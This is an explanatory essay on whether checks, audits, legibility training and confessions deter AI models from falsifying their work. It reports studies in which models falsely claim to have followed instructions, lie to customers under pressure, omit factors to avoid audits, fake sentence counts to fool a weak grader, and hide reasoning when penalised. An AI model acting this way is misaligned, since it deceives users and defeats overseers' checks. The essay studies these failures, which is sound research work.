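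An accountant caught inventing figures can lose a job, but a model loses nothing when a user catches an invented balance. Training can deter invention, though, because a grader scores the model's answers and higher-scoring behavior becomes more common. Suppose an invented balance earns one point more than an admission that the model couldn't calculate it, and the grader deducts five points when it detects the invention. If it detects 11.2% of inventions, the average penalty is 0.56 points, so training will favor inventing balances. A ten-point penalty averages 1.12 points, which favors the admission. The deterrent depends on how often the grader detects inventions, so it matters little that few users recalculate anything, unless the developer also trains the model on users' ratings.

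Mentioning a check in the conversation, such as an upcoming audit, could also deter a model from falsifying its work, even if no penalty ever follows. The model may reason that a false claim would be risky, or it may write more carefully because people in its training text do so when they expect an audit.

### Asking a model to certify its method

In an undated post, Halstead and Westover describe giving OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, a short Python program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427 by trying one divisor after another. They told the model to carry out the program exactly, without skipping steps, and then to say whether it had skipped any.

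The program should try every divisor from 2 to 1861, then return 1861 and 3407. The model consistently failed to find any factors, yet it often assured the user that it had skipped nothing. The program takes a moment to run, and the result can be checked by multiplying 1861 × 3407 = 6,340,427.

In the published example, a summary of the reasoning trace seems to show the model noticing that it had skipped steps and then deciding to say that it hadn't. The example was chosen because it was so blatant.

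The false assurances seem to have depended on the model's confidence. The program contained a false comment, "test with a prime number". When Halstead and Westover removed it, the model still almost always called the number prime, but it was much less likely to claim falsely that it had tried every divisor.

They attribute this to how OpenAI trained these models. For part of that training, a grader scored the model's answers without access to its reasoning. Suppose the model detects, just before it has to answer, that it took a shortcut the user had forbidden. It can start again, admit the shortcut or claim that it followed the instructions. A grader with only the answer can't check whether that claim is true, so it can't penalize a false one. For claims about method, p is then zero, and no penalty would be large enough to deter false ones.

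Halstead and Westover add that a false claim helps the model only if the answer looks right. If the answer is wrong, the grader would probably be more lenient towards a model that had admitted its shortcut. This fits the effect of the comment, which made the model more confident that the number was prime. They predict that more training of this kind would produce more false assurances.

The model may also have falsified its work because it misunderstood the rules. OpenAI's published specification for model behavior let a later instruction from the user override the rule against lying, so a model might take an absurd request to try thousands of divisors by hand as an invitation to pretend. If this misunderstanding explains the lying, a more capable model trained on the same specification should lie less.

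To test their explanation, they compared OpenAI's o1 with o1-preview, which they understood to have skipped the relevant stage of training. According to the summary, o1-preview lied in 6.7% of trials and o1 in 27%, but the counts in the table work out to about 40% and 82%, so neither set of figures is reliable enough to use.

All five versions of the prompt in the comparison also asked for only the program's result, followed by a statement about whether the model had followed instructions. Such a statement gives the reader no work to check and adds another claim that can be false. If the model had listed each divisor and remainder, a reader could have noticed a gap or checked a line.

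Another of their prompts tells a model to sort six numbers by trying their possible orders one at a time and then say whether it skipped any. Six numbers are easy to sort without this procedure, so the model can give the right list with a false account of how it got it.

### Telling a model that someone may check

A prompt can forbid made-up answers, but the small models that wrote the Project Euler programs typed in numbers despite a ban on known answers. A prompt can also warn that someone may check. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on seven models with downloadable weights.

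The seven models filled in records from given facts in five scenarios, including a tax report and a statement of album sales. A record counted as distorted if it invented something, contradicted the facts, left out a required disclosure or followed a reporting rule that conflicted with the facts. Adding a notice that the record might be checked lowered distortion in seven of the 35 combinations of model and scenario, raised it in five and made no difference in 23.

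This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the notice had little distortion to deter. In the same set of experiments, the models distorted only 3.5% of records when the prompt didn't mention an evaluation.

Qi and colleagues also told models that they were taking part in an evaluation. In a version of the task where the models used tools and distorted more records, this lowered the average distortion rate from 32.4% to 25.4%, but nearly all of the decreases were inconsistent across the three repetitions. An evaluation also differs from an audit in that a model may change its behavior because it thinks the situation isn't real.

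Giving the models a reason to distort had a much larger effect. In the album scenario, the normal rule based the public figure on actual sales. The researchers replaced it with a publicity rule that required the model to give journalists 50,000, a figure from the distribution records. Across all scenarios, such substitutions raised the average distortion rate from 1.2% to 24.8%.

A second experiment varied the real chance of detection. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which a model plays a company's customer-service agent. The model first answers a neutral question to show that it knows what the customer is owed, then talks to a simulated customer while under private pressure to deny the claim. For example, it may know that a refund should go to the customer's card but have a target for keeping the money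 as store credit.

The simulated customers ranged from trusting to skeptical, and the skeptical ones were quicker to look up the company's policy. Across 18 models, the agents lied in about a quarter of the scored conversations, whatever the customer's attitude. Among the 11 models that lied most, skeptical customers caught 72% of the lies, compared with 32% for trusting customers, but the models lied to both about equally often.

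The agents weren't told the customer's attitude and had to infer it from the conversation. The results therefore suggest that a higher chance of detection doesn't deter a model that fails to notice it or take it into account. A model that knew about the risk might behave differently. The averages also combine very different rates of lying. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied under this pressure, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time.

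### Checking only what the model reports

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that concentrating limited checks on whatever a model says is important can reward the model for leaving things out.

They studied explanations of decisions rather than calculations. A model answers a question and then rates how much each factor in the question influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. To check a rating, the auditor changes that factor a few times and records how often the answer changes. The model's penalty for each factor checked is:

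penalty = (reported influence − measured influence)²

Even an honest model will usually receive some penalty, because a few trials measure a factor's influence only roughly. If the true influence is u and the auditor runs n trials, the average penalty for an honest report is u(1 − u)/n. With a true influence of 0.5 and three trials, that is 0.083. A model that reports zero for the same factor receives an average penalty of 0.333 if the auditor checks that factor.

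Suppose the chance of a check is proportional to the reported influence. The auditor then never checks a factor reported as zero, so the model can avoid all penalties by reporting zero for everything. The table shows average penalties for two factors that each have a true influence of 0.5, when the auditor can make only one check.

| How the auditor chooses | Honest report | Zero for both factors |
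|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported influence | 0.083 | 0 |
| At random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% at random, the rest in proportion | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 30% at random, the rest in proportion | 0.083 | 0.100 |

The remedy is to reserve part of the existing budget for checks that don't depend on the report, which doesn't require any extra checks. In this example, honesty has the lower penalty once the reserved share exceeds 25%. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 10% was enough in almost every case, probably because many factors had either a strong influence or none, and these are easier to measure.

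They also considered giving the model a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks. That removes the reward for withholding factors, but it lets the model gain by claiming that irrelevant factors mattered.

A simulated agent that always chose the best-scoring report behaved much as the theory predicts. With proportional checks, it reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and set the rest to zero. With random checks, it was always truthful, and with a 10% reserve, it was truthful about 98% of the time.

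Five real language models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, followed the theory less closely. When the prompt listed several possible reports with the expected reward for each, the models nearly always chose the one with the highest reward, so they hid factors under proportional checks and told the truth under random ones. This was an easy test, because they only had to follow an instruction to pick the largest number from a list. When the prompt described only the auditing rule, the models chose the truthful report much less often under random checks, even though it still had the highest expected reward. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their choices moved in the predicted direction, most clearly in the two strongest models.

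The same problem could arise with calculations. Suppose a training grader reruns every formula a model displays and takes off points for mismatches, but ignores numbers that have no formula. Honest formulas sometimes fail for harmless reasons such as rounding, so the model would score better by displaying fewer of them. The grader could prevent this by also checking some numbers at random and penalizing any that have no support.

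### Rewarding work that is easy to check

Developers can also train models to write solutions that a checker can follow. In an early example from OpenAI, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for right answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

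The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned points for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, it earned points for wrong solutions that did. After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds.

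The clearer solutions were less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the original game, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get right answers. The sneaky prover's mistakes also seemed to become harder for people to spot, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

This training mainly raises d, the chance that a check finds the problem. It also deters falsification somewhat by penalizing a helpful prover for a convincing wrong solution. But the grader had the correct answers, so it could catch every wrong result without reading the work. It could not penalize a right answer for a false account of how the model got it. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility ignores how the model reasoned. Claude's false explanation of 36 + 59, which described carrying the 1, could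 earn full marks.

Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and a "translator" then rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. On a test of school problems, the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

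The translator writes its version after the answer is fixed, so the reader sees a post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the solver's answer, but its steps may not be the ones that produced that answer. The method also doesn't deter the solver from making things up, because it rewards the solver only for right answers.

### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach. After the model answers, it is prompted for a second output listing the requirements for the answer and whether the answer met them. A separate grader scores this "confession" only for honesty. The score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

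In one experiment, a model learned to falsify the work it showed because doing so helped it fool the grader. The model was trained to write text in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the grader was a weak model that was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the count was wrong.

As training continued, the grader became worse at detecting failed answers. The same weak grader scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

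*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses expected rewards to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then admit it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them has the higher expected reward. If the model then denies cheating in its confession, it might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily verify this, so an honest admission should succeed more than half the time and have a higher expected reward than a denial.

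This argument is strongest for deliberate cheating, which leaves evidence the model can point to. It is weaker when a model reports that nothing went wrong, because checking that claim can be as hard as checking the original answer. A model that learned which faults the grader overlooks could omit those faults. So far, Barak and colleagues report that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion. They also warn that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked without mentioning problems nobody asked about.

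Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved, so it doesn't mean the model confessed to 95.6% of its faults.

OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it. By design, the developer does not penalize a falsification that the model confesses, so the loss in the deterrence formula is zero. If the developer took points off an answer whenever the model confessed, the model would have a reason to falsify less, but also a reason to stop confessing.

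Training on outcomes reduced lying in one experiment with KnownLieBench. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on conversations in which the customer received what they were owed. On new cases, its lying rate under pressure fell from 51% to 40%. Another method with the same goal produced a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. Results for a larger model were too uncertain to confirm the effect.

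The researchers also selected training conversations according to whether another AI model judged that the agent had lied. Favoring conversations without lies hardly changed the lying rate. But in a separate test without the business pressure, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 76%, and training in favor of lying had almost the same effect. The uncertainty is large, but a developer who looked only at how often the model lied would have missed the change. Similarly, penalizing what a model's visible reasoning reveals can teach it to hide the reasoning while continuing the behavior.

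### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have compared how often models falsify calculations with and without a requirement to show work. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether the requirement deters falsification, or by how much.

Ran and colleagues came close to testing whether having to show work deters falsification. They gave models the same 436 environmental science problems in two formats, one requiring code and one asking for answers in prose. But they confirmed only ten fabricated executions, too few to compare the formats. Qwen-3.6-27B produced two of them, one in each format. The researchers also searched only for claims to have run something, so they would have missed a number that a model made up without such a claim.

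Code can also reduce made-up numbers just by making the honest calculation easier. Some of these problems require repeated calculation, such as finding a particle's diameter when a correction in the formula depends on that same diameter. Models working in prose often stopped after one round or merely said more rounds were needed, whereas with code they could repeat the calculation until the result settled.

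*Paper Pilot* (2026), which presents a system for drafting scientific papers, tested how often two models invented numbers. It gave them small sets of results and asked for findings, including some the data couldn't support. Without safeguards, GPT-4o mini invented a number for every unsupported finding, and GPT-5.2 did so for 73% of them. The invented numbers included significance levels and computing times. When the system required numbers to match the supplied data, the share of all reported numbers that were fabricated fell from 21% to 5% for one model and from 13% to 4% for the other. But enforcing this rule is different from asking a model to show its work, and it can keep invented numbers out of a paper without making the model less inclined to invent them.

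The cleaner test suggested earlier could use the same tasks and tools under three sets of instructions. The first would ask only for a number, the second would also ask for the work, and the third would ask for both and say that software will rerun the work. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of having to show work, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of expecting a check.

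Tests of whether showing work deters falsification should include some tasks that the model can't complete honestly, such as averaging the numbers in a file that failed to upload. Researchers could then count made-up numbers without working out what happened inside the model. They should count false descriptions of the method separately, because a model that gives only a number has fewer chances to misdescribe its method.

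The number of tasks needed for the test would depend on how often models falsify. If they made up 10% of the numbers when asked only for a number, then by a standard calculation about 430 tasks per set of instructions would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. If falsification were as rare as the confirmed fabrications in Ran and colleagues' search, about 10 in 21,000 answers, the same chance of detecting a fall by half would require roughly 100,000 tasks per set.
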